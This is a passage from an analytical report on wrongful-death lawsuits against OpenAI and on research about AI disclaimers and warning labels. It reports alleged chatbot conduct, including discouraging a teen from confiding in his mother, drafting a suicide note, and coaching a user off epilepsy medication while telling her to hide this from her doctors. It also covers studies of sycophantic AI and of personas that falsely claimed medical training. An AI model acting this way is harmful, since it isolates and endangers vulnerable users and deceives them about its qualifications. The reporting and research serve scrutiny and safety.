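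None of these is a status disclosure or deals with the belief that somebody is watching over the user. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI gave no warning about becoming dependent on ChatGPT or using it in place of other people, and that the referral messages made things worse by giving a false impression of safety. The claim about the referral messages is plausible for a parent glancing at the screen, who would see a helpline number and be reassured.

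OpenAI knew that teenagers were using ChatGPT this way. The complaint quotes Altman as saying that they use it "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". The age rule could have involved parents, but only if someone enforced it. A separate October 2026 lawsuit, described by El Cronista, alleges that OpenAI never checks for a parent's consent and argues that under California law the terms are void for anyone who accepted them as a minor.

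The Raines also argue from licensing law. California defines psychotherapy broadly, as the use of psychological methods to help someone change unhelpful feelings and behavior. The complaint claims that ChatGPT did this, through open-ended questions and "clinical empathy", without a license and without the parental involvement that the state generally requires when a minor gets counseling. Unlike Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies, which depends on a character that used a doctor's title, the Raines' theory doesn't require proof that ChatGPT used a title or that Adam believed he was in therapy. Its weakness is that good friends also ask open-ended questions and show empathy, and they don't need a license to do so.

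### OpenAI's answer

In its answer on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and said that a full reading of the chats shows that the death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its best-known point is that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

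The company also pointed to Adam's history. He had told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. These thoughts had started when he was 11, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. By OpenAI's account, Adam also said he had increased his dose of a medication that worsened his depression and made him suicidal. PC Gamer adds that he had looked for information about suicide elsewhere. He also told ChatGPT that in the days and weeks before he died he had "repeatedly reached out to people, including trusted persons in his life" (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025), and that they had ignored him.

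Finally, OpenAI argued that Adam's own "misuse" and "unauthorised use" caused or contributed to the harm, since its terms of use forbade him to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also cited the clause on not relying on ChatGPT's output. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and said it blamed Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

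The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Raines' complaint mentions crisis resources and "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", so they don't really deny that ChatGPT made referrals. They say that the referrals were perfunctory and that ChatGPT carried on afterwards. OpenAI's number can't settle this unless we know what came before and after each referral. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so 100 referrals would be about one for every 13 mentions. The other things ChatGPT told their son matter more than the count. If it sent him to "trusted individuals" on some days and on another advised him against confiding in his mother, that advice partly undid the referrals, and it was more personal.

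Adam's earlier history isn't in dispute either. The original complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This seriously weakens the claim that ChatGPT created the danger, but it doesn't show that the conversations made no difference. ChatGPT was also responding to someone who had told it how long he had been at risk.

OpenAI's argument that people ignored Adam's cries for help relies on what he told ChatGPT, which had encouraged him to see things that way. The complaint describes only one such incident, when his mother didn't remark on the injury, which she may not have seen.

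OpenAI's argument from its terms of use seems to me the weakest part of its answer as an account of what happened, however a court rules on it. OpenAI prohibited users from having these conversations but, if the amended complaint quotes its rules for the model correctly, instructed ChatGPT to keep them going.

 A teenager in distress would have learned what was allowed from how ChatGPT responded, and it responded by inviting him to go on.

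Readers outside the case can't yet check most of this. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Being willing to release more of them counts slightly in the family's favor.

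### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

An earlier statement from OpenAI helps explain how both sides could be right about the referrals. On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledges that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its own rules.

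OpenAI's explanation is that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Early on, a mention of suicide stands out, and the model responds as it was trained to. After hundreds of intimate messages, it may instead continue the pattern of its own earlier replies.

According to the complaint, GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-question tests, but 73.5% of the time when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. The later questions may also have been harder, so length might not account for the whole drop. But Adam's conversations were much more like the longer test conversations than the single questions.

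OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general, so this doesn't prove what went wrong in his case. But it does make the number of referrals less reassuring, because a safeguard that works at the start of a conversation and weakens later fails users who have come to depend on ChatGPT.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI claimed to have reduced responses that fall short of what it wants by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in long, difficult conversations above 95%.

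### Amaurie Lacey

Amaurie Lacey died on June 2, 2025, at 17. His father, Cedric Lacey, sued OpenAI that November, and his case and the Raines' are now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. According to the lawsuit, Amaurie "began using ChatGPT for help" (Fortune, 2025). Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by his father's lawyers, alleges that he formed an intense relationship with ChatGPT, withdrew from other people and activities, and became dependent on it within weeks. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him explicit information about a method.

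Amaurie's case resembles Adam's in outline, but there is much less evidence about whether Amaurie believed ChatGPT was his therapist. The phrase "for help" could mean help with anything. The summary includes none of his messages, and most of its description of ChatGPT would fit any user of GPT-4o. At one point it refers to "Hannah's case", apparently because someone copied the text from another lawsuit's page. His father's legal claims don't depend on whether Amaurie believed ChatGPT was a therapist. One of them rests on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

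### Mathias Habib and the philosophy mentor

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died on April 22, 2026. His parents, who sued OpenAI on October 14, describe him as a boy at the top of his class with no history of mental illness, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that for nearly three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars.

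In January 2026 he decided to read the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. He first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, which suggests he was being careful. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT moved the discussion to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports the suit's claim that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He believes the conversations convinced his son that a person of good character was bound to suffer.

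On March 30, shortly after 2 a.m., Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should end his life. The suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. Khaberni's *عائلة لبنانية تقاضي OPEN AI* reports a further allegation that its answer referred to freedom. Thubron reports that OpenAI had by then barred ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, and the family says the company had a record of his age.

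The family's side isn't consistent about how much he used ChatGPT. In a Tech Justice Law (2026) press release, his father describes "a few conversations" over three months, while a lawyer for the family describes months of conversations. Tech Justice Law also says that ChatGPT led him into philosophy "unprompted". He had raised Stoicism himself, but ChatGPT could still have introduced the darker authors that came later without being asked. The family reports that the police found no conflict at home and named the philosophical discussions as a contributing factor, but the police would have had trouble separating the effect of those discussions from that of anything the 15-year-old kept to himself.

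If the account is broadly right, a user doesn't have to see a chatbot as a caregiver to come to harm. Mathias went to ChatGPT with a question about a book. A notice that it was not a licensed therapist would have seemed irrelevant, because he wasn't looking for one. He seems to have trusted it as a well-read teacher, and he needed a warning that it might keep developing an idea in whatever direction the conversation was heading, without detecting the idea's effect on him. On May 14, 2026, three weeks after his death, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to recognize this kind of gradually emerging risk.

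The contrast with Adam is only partial. When Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should end his life, he was asking a question that people bring to counselors, and ChatGPT may have become one for him that night without a change of subject. Adam confided in ChatGPT as if it were a counselor but doesn't seem to have expected it to rescue him. He tried to get his mother to notice his injury and wanted someone in the house to find what he left out, which he wouldn't have needed to do if he had believed ChatGPT would send help. Believing that ChatGPT was a caregiver may have given him a reason to keep returning and somewhere other than his family to take his distress.

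"ChatGPT had twenty-three days to warn a mother, but it never did," Mathias's mother said in a statement quoted by LBCI. OpenAI had written in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, and that it was still exploring ways to contact someone on a user's behalf. Mathias's father told Focal News that the family had felt he was "totally safe". He now wants ChatGPT kept from talking with children unless whoever is doing the talking has a license.

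## Adults who used ChatGPT as a counselor

In the fall of 2024, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, gave ChatGPT a popular Reddit prompt that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Over the following months she told Harry about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her human therapist, and in February 2025 she died by suicide. Her parents learned about Harry that July, when her best friend checked her chat logs. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about the logs in the New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025).

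Two other adults, Austin Gordon and Alice Carrier, gradually came to confide in ChatGPT, much as Adam Raine did. A third, Bowen Wan, allegedly relied on it instead of her doctors.

### What Harry advised

Reiley gave the nearly 1,800-page log to a reporter for NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT as a personal assistant, to look up recipes, edit her résumé and suggest names for a puppy. As Harry, ChatGPT introduced itself as "your personal therapist" and asked what it should call her.

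Much of Harry's advice was ordinary self-help, such as morning light, exercise, gratitude lists, journaling and breathing exercises. Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, calls its response to Rottenberg's anxiety reasonable and the steps it suggested evidence-based. But Rottenberg also asked Harry about psychiatric drugs, sleep medication and supplements, including what doses it recommended and whether the drugs might interact. Reiley told NPR that she felt "blind rage" when she saw it answering like a qualified professional, though she acknowledged her daughter had asked for the advice.

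Harry also told her to get human help. According to the television station WKBW, the prompt included instructions to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals or outside resources. If so, ChatGPT didn't fully comply. When she wrote that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery, it first advised her to seek professional support, then recommended a safety plan, a list of emergency contacts and the 988 crisis line. In early November she wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, and Harry urged her to reach out to someone "right now, if you can".

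It is unclear whether Rottenberg ever called 988. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points. That may be part of the reason, but Rottenberg had also told Harry that she had not mentioned her suicidal thoughts to anyone and didn't plan to.

Harry later wrote a suicide note for Reiley's daughter after at first refusing, according to NPR. In Reiley's essay, Harry only improved a note. In both accounts, the result didn't sound like her daughter.

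### What her human therapist did not know

Rottenberg had more human support than many people who confide in chatbots. She was living with her parents, who had found her a local therapist and several doctors. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. She told Harry that she was not being truthful with the therapist, and Reiley says the therapist had no idea she was suicidal.

Reiley writes that in December, two months before her death, her daughter told her parents she was suicidal but assured them that it would pass and that they didn't have to worry. Her parents therefore knew about her suicidal thoughts, but not about the plan she had described to Harry a month earlier. Reiley's account conflicts with WKBW's report that nobody knew she was considering suicide and that only Harry received a warning.

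Reiley argues that a human clinician would have had to act if her daughter had told them what she told Harry. When a patient reports suicidal thoughts like her daughter's, a therapist typically interrupts the session to go through a checklist and make a safety plan. A therapist might also have recommended hospital care or had her daughter committed involuntarily. Harry suggested a safety plan but couldn't make her complete one, and according to Reiley it never assessed how likely she was to attempt suicide. It also didn't challenge her harshest judgments of herself.

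NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit and struggled with suicidal thoughts herself as a young adult. She said ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's requests but "wasn't necessarily responding to the state of mind that she was in". If a suicidal client asked Whiteside for a morning routine, she would first talk about the suicidal thoughts, including when they started that day and what happened just before. She would also have wanted to know why Rottenberg wouldn't tell her therapist. Whiteside saw shame throughout the log, and ChatGPT neither recognized it nor helped Rottenberg find a way to tell anyone.

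Her criticism is more useful than the complaint that ChatGPT made too few referrals. Rottenberg already had a therapist but was hiding the truth from them, so advice to see one didn't address the problem. Even without a license or the power to call for help, ChatGPT could have asked whether she was being honest with her therapist.

Reiley and her husband chose not to sue. "Harry didn't kill Sophie," she wrote, but she believes the chatbot made it easier for her daughter to hide how ill she was. OpenAI told the Times in 2025 that it was developing better tools to detect distress. A year later it told NPR that the case was heartbreaking and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for professional mental health care". It also pointed to Trusted Contact, an option it had added in May 2026 that lets users name someone who agrees to be contacted in a crisis. If ChatGPT detects a possible risk of suicide,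 trained staff review the conversation and may send that person a short notice that includes none of the chat.

For users who sign up, this does a small part of what a therapist would do. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention center at Johns Hopkins, called it a small step in the right direction that leaves the responsibility with the user. She would prefer that a trained person could join the conversation. People who have decided to tell nobody, as Rottenberg had, are among the least likely to turn the option on.

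### Why an identity disclosure would have told her nothing

Rottenberg had to know that she was using a program that would play whatever part she gave it, because she had instructed it to be a therapist called Harry. She used the same program for cover letters, and Reiley describes the relationship as practical and not romantic. A notice saying "You are talking to an AI" would not have contradicted the role, since she had asked for an AI therapist.

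A status disclosure would at least have contradicted Harry's claim to be her therapist. But that claim came from her own prompt, so she would probably have seen the notice as a brief break in the role-play. She also had a licensed therapist to compare Harry with.

She also does not seem to have believed that Harry had a duty of care, and may have confided in it because it had none. Reiley suspects that her daughter kept the worst from her human therapist because she feared being sent to a hospital, and that talking to a chatbot "had fewer consequences". A plain statement that nobody was monitoring the conversation would help a user who expects a rescue, but it might only have reassured her.

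She could still have overestimated how good Harry was. A prompt can make ChatGPT sound like a therapist, but doesn't give it clinical training or make it check on anyone the next day. Her questions about doses suggest that she took its opinion somewhat seriously, which would be therapeutic misestimation. A better notice would appear when a limitation mattered and state it specifically. When she mentioned her plan, for example, ChatGPT could have told her that a clinician would now assess how much danger she was in, and that it couldn't do this reliably.

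### Two cases of drift

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old in Colorado, started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly for silly stories and jokes to share with his partner. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* reports that on Valentine's Day 2024 he told ChatGPT he loved it, to see what it would say. It replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025 the reply was "I love you too." Between the two replies, OpenAI had released the more flattering GPT-4o and Gordon had confided far more in ChatGPT. Both probably contributed to the change.

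That year he broke up with his partner and told ChatGPT that he wanted her back. It told him he could keep talking to it "no matter what you do", and agreed with him that getting back together was a bad idea for now. He died by suicide that fall, and his mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI early in 2026. Her complaint alleges that ChatGPT went from a resource to a friend, then "an unlicensed therapist" and finally a "suicide coach", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. It also alleges that ChatGPT turned his favorite children's book, *Goodnight Moon*, into an argument for letting go of life.

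The lawyers describe ChatGPT as an "unlicensed therapist", but the messages quoted in the press don't show that Gordon saw it that way. He already had a human therapist and was taking medication, according to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*. He and ChatGPT called each other Seeker and Juniper and exchanged declarations of love. This looks more like Sewell Setzer's attachment to Dany than Rottenberg's use of Harry, although Gordon was using a general-purpose assistant.

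Gordon also had a more specific warning than most notices would give. His mother says he knew about Adam Raine's death and worried that ChatGPT was manipulating him too. He kept using it. She wants the court to order prominent warnings about psychological risks, along with measures that don't depend on the user's judgment, such as automatically ending conversations about suicide and alerting an emergency contact. His case suggests that these measures matter more than warnings. OpenAI called his death "a very tragic situation", said it was reviewing the lawsuit and noted that it had kept improving ChatGPT's responses to distress. But Gordon was reportedly still using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had left available after replacing it as the default in August 2025.

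Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal with borderline personality disorder, began asking ChatGPT about computers and game consoles in November 2023. By the following March she was telling it about loneliness, a breakup and her gender identity. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for her mother, alleges that ChatGPT had become "something resembling a close confidant or even a therapist". Carrier died by suicide in July 2025.

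The complaint blames GPT-4o and its updates for the harm, but by its own dates Carrier was confiding in ChatGPT two months before GPT-4o came out. It also describes ChatGPT's replies throughout 2024 as appropriate. When she asked in March 2024 how to deal with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT recommended talking to someone she trusted, calling a helpline, getting therapy and making a safety plan. As late as January 2025, ChatGPT encouraged her to seek human connection after she said she wanted to hurt herself. If this account is right, she had been confiding in ChatGPT for most of a year before its advice became dangerous, and by then she had good reason to trust it.

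Its replies were very different by June 2025, when she wrote that she was thinking about ways to kill herself. It told her that she needed someone to sit in the darkness with her, and added, "Let me be that person." When it suggested a crisis line on another occasion, she answered that such lines only call the police or hang up. ChatGPT agreed that for people like her, calling one could "feel downright dangerous", and said it wouldn't push the idea that night. A counselor might also have accepted that crisis lines had let her down, but would then have looked for someone else she could call, whereas ChatGPT offered to stay with her itself.

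ChatGPT also sided with the user against her partner, though its only information about the partner came from the user's messages. It suggested that the partner was seeing someone else when, according to the complaint, the partner was with her family at her father's house.

The complaint isn't entirely consistent about whether ChatGPT referred Carrier to professional help. It alleges that ChatGPT immediately stopped doing so, but also acknowledges that the day before she died it gave her a crisis number and told her to reach out to someone. Its stronger claim is that ChatGPT repeatedly followed such advice with invitations to keep talking.

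The complaint concedes that Carrier knew she was communicating with "a non-sentient product" but "felt the connection was real". Later it argues that ChatGPT's humanlike style concealed its artificial nature and that users would not recognize its expressions of care as automatic. The first account seems more likely for Carrier, since she was a programmer who had started with technical questions. If so, telling her that ChatGPT was an AI would have told her nothing new. The complaint asks instead for warnings about emotional dependency, which it says OpenAI did not provide.

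KSL's *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* quotes her mother as saying that ChatGPT became a confidant, a best friend and "a therapist at times". The phrase "at times" fits the way ChatGPT drifted into the role. Rottenberg assigned it the role with a single prompt, which OpenAI could in principle have detected and answered with a notice or a refusal. With Carrier and Gordon, ChatGPT took on the role without such a prompt, so OpenAI had no comparable moment to step in.

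In the month after Carrier's death, ten months before her mother sued, OpenAI wrote in general terms about "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a February order from the California Superior Court, lists Gordon's case alongside the Raines' in the coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law expects Carrier's case to join them.

### Bowen Wan and the medication plan

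Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was 14. In November 2025 Amazon told her she would lose her job, and she began to worry that her seizure medication was affecting her speech and would hurt her chances in interviews. Her parents allege that in January 2026 ChatGPT drew up a day-by-day schedule for stopping the drug within weeks. She died in February, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

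The most damaging allegation in the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, is that ChatGPT told Wan before an appointment not to mention the reduction to her doctors, and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. If this is true, ChatGPT encouraged Wan's secrecy, whereas Rottenberg decided for herself to keep things from her therapist, and Harry told her to seek help.

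Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 of the messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. ChatGPT reportedly attributed her doctors' advice to "risk aversion" and told her "absolutely not to worry" when she described symptoms that resembled her earlier seizures. She was a software engineer and had doctors, so she had little need for a notice that ChatGPT was neither a person nor her physician. A general warning that it could be wrong would have supported her doubts, but ChatGPT could respond to each doubt as she raised it.

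Wan's neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, said that he would not have considered taking her off the drug and that advising her to stop it would have amounted to malpractice, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. This failure is easier to judge than those in the other cases because a specialist who knew her history considered the plan plainly wrong, whereas counselors can reasonably disagree about how hard to press a client who rejects crisis lines.

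Her parents sued on October 27, 2026, and accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, among other things. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said she had used an older model it has since withdrawn, that newer ones are better at recognizing urgent situations, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on February 13, about a day after she died. Khaama Press notes that no court has yet decided whether stopping the medication caused her death.

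### Whether an assistant should accept the role

OpenAI's published rules leave room for ChatGPT to act as a therapist, because none of them covers what it should do when a user asks it to be one. The company's usage policies bar people from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and OpenAI relies on this rule in defending itself against the Raines' lawsuit. The Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave, discourages regulated medical advice, but IBTimes UK reports that this guidance has less authority than the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, which users cannot override. The Raines' amended complaint also quotes an instruction to give users a space to "feel heard and understood".

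Wan's parents argue that medical advice should have had the same hard limit as copyright. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," their complaint states. They are right that OpenAI could have given the rule more authority. But medical advice is harder to define than a copied passage, which is fairly easy to define. It ranges from explaining a side effect to planning how to stop a drug, and a ban on all of it would also keep ChatGPT from telling someone what to do about a missed dose. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. It launched a dedicated health service in January 2026, the same month Wan allegedly got her schedule. A narrower hard rule, against plans to stop prescribed medication without a doctor, would have covered her case and still allowed most health questions.

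The best argument for a chatbot accepting the role of therapist is that people in distress will ask it for help anyway. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that people turn to chatbots partly because they feel like a burden to others, and that chatbots are free, always available and nonjudgmental. A refusal could make these people feel like even more of a burden. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users have conversations each week that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which NPR calculates is more than 1.35 million people. Even Reiley, who has good reason to object, wrote that Harry said "many of the right things" and that some people surely benefit.

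However, the title of therapist implies work that ChatGPT doesn't do. Reiley told Chatterjee that this was why it troubled her that Harry called itself one. The role can also lend authority to advice outside therapy, as it may have done when Rottenberg asked about doses. A clinical style can also hurt people who never use the chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that her ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as psychologically defective, then sent them to her family and clients.

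ChatGPT could decline to call itself a user's personal therapist and still help with things like a morning routine or a breathing exercise, while referring questions about doses to a pharmacist or doctor. Users would lose little, and ChatGPT would avoid making a false claim. This would probably not have changed much for Rottenberg, who knew Harry was a chatbot, and it would not have helped Gordon or Carrier, because neither had asked ChatGPT to be their therapist.

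Reiley asks whether ChatGPT could require a user who mentions suicide to complete a safety plan before it gives any further advice. This requirement would apply to all three, because it depends on what users disclose and not on what they call the chatbot. Clinicians would have to test whether people fill in the plan honestly or just to get past it. The requirement might also lead a user as private as Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, to hide them from the chatbot.

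## What disclosures do to users' beliefs

Nobody can know whether a better notice would have helped Sophie Rottenberg or Alice Carrier. But researchers have counted how often chatbots disclose their limits and run experiments on how people respond when they know a message comes from an AI. So far, warnings have changed people's opinions of a chatbot more than they have reduced its influence. A notice that only identifies the chatbot as an AI seems to do little for people who already know that.

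### How often models disclose that they are not qualified

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked language models from five companies 500 medical questions, three times each. The questions came from common web searches, and 100 concerned mental health. The team counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Suggestions to see a doctor didn't count.

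Newer models included disclaimers far less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2022, had them in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. On mental-health questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 80.7% and GPT-4's was 43.7%, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, had no disclaimers on any subject. However, the trend depends on a few models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one from 2022, and most of the 2024 average came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. The team also tested the models through developer interfaces, so the count excludes any notices displayed in the products themselves.

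A larger audit from November 2026 found that most current models still rarely include such disclaimers. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to invented cases, such as someone who has been depressed for four months. They wrote each case as a clinician, a caregiver and a patient might describe it, then added a question such as "What would you recommend for me?" Overall, 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified. When the case was in a caregiver's or patient's words, 95% of answers recommended a professional and 14% included a disclaimer.

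| Model | Answers to patients that recommended a professional | Answers to patients with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

These figures don't continue the series that Sharma and colleagues began, because the prompts were different. GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental-health answers in one audit but in only 12% of its answers to patients in the other, which shows how much prompts can matter. The referral figures may also be somewhat high. Flathers and colleagues used a language model to classify the answers, and in a sample that people also checked, it found a recommendation to see a professional in 85% of answers, while the people found one in 74%. Still, such errors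 are too small to explain the gap between referrals and disclaimers. When someone describes their depression to a current model, the answer will nearly always recommend seeing a professional, but most models' answers won't mention that the model isn't one.

Models disclose even less when they play a professional. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 openly downloadable models how they had acquired their knowledge and three related questions. Without a professional persona, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of their answers. With one, the average fell to 36.2%, ranging from 60.1% for a financial advisor to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models playing a neurosurgeon described medical school and surgical residencies.

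Diep didn't test a therapist persona or ask the models directly whether they were AIs, but the result fits what testers saw on Character.AI. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon persona's instructions raised the disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, whereas a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A company could easily add the more specific sentence to every character's instructions, though about a third of the answers in the test still lacked a disclosure.

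### When people know they are talking to an AI

A label can matter a good deal when people might otherwise think a person wrote the message. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply to people's accounts of emotional situations, but the researchers labeled some of the replies as human. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The benefit shrank when they suspected an AI had helped. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made little difference to replies that mainly showed understanding, but mattered more for replies that expressed care or shared the person's feelings.

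These results apply best to Koko, whose users expected to hear from other people. Most users in the other cases knew from the start that they were using a chatbot. People who know this can still value its support. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between human and AI replies that were truthfully labeled. They chose human replies more often but rated AI replies higher. The ratings are hard to interpret because the people who chose AI may be the ones who like it.

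Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, dealt with this problem by assigning partners at random. Participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then told them which partner they would get, and they talked with that partner for five minutes. The AI clearly outscored the human only among participants who had wanted an AI.

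But after five minutes of sympathetic conversation, participants rated the AI's emotional support 0.91 standard deviations higher than they had expected, and the rating also rose among those who had asked for a human. For a future conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The experiment didn't compare different notices, but the AI became more appealing even though all the participants knew what they were talking to.

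The effect can also build up over weeks. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned impersonal topics. People may not act on these stated preferences, but the shift occurred with an ordinary assistant that nobody had instructed to give emotional support.

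### An experiment on warning labels

The most direct test of a notice comes from Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the conversation throughout:

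- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong.
- The third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, probably because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less (d = -0.18 for moral trust with the second banner), consider it less objective, and be less likely to want to use it again. But participants felt just as understood and cared for, and the warnings did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

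A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence interval for the second banner's effect on people's belief that they were right extended to -0.19, slightly beyond the 0.15 the team had set as the smallest effect worth detecting. The conversations were also short, with eight messages from the user, and concerned disputes with other people rather than suicidal thoughts. Even so, the result resembles the case of Austin Gordon, who worried that ChatGPT was manipulating him but kept using it.

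Disclosures in the chatbot's own messages may have a similarly limited effect. In *CompanionSim* (2026), US participants liked companion chatbots less when the chatbots acknowledged being AI, and had less "cognitive trust" in them (roughly, trust in their competence). The study reports no such drop in "affective", or emotional, trust, which probably matters more to someone who treats a chatbot as a confidant.

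### Could reminders make things worse?

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that repeated "not human" reminders might fail or even cause harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their reasoning. People attached to chatbots generally know the chatbots are not human, and many confide in them because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could encourage the dependence it is supposed to prevent.

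They also warn that a reminder may hurt. People who get comfort from a chatbot can be sad that it isn't human, and repeated reminders may make someone who feels they have nobody else lonelier. In the worst case, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo connected this fear to two teenagers who had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community whose members try to move into alternate realities, sometimes with the help of chatbots. She acknowledged that it is unclear whether this interest led to the risky chatbot use or whether other problems caused both.

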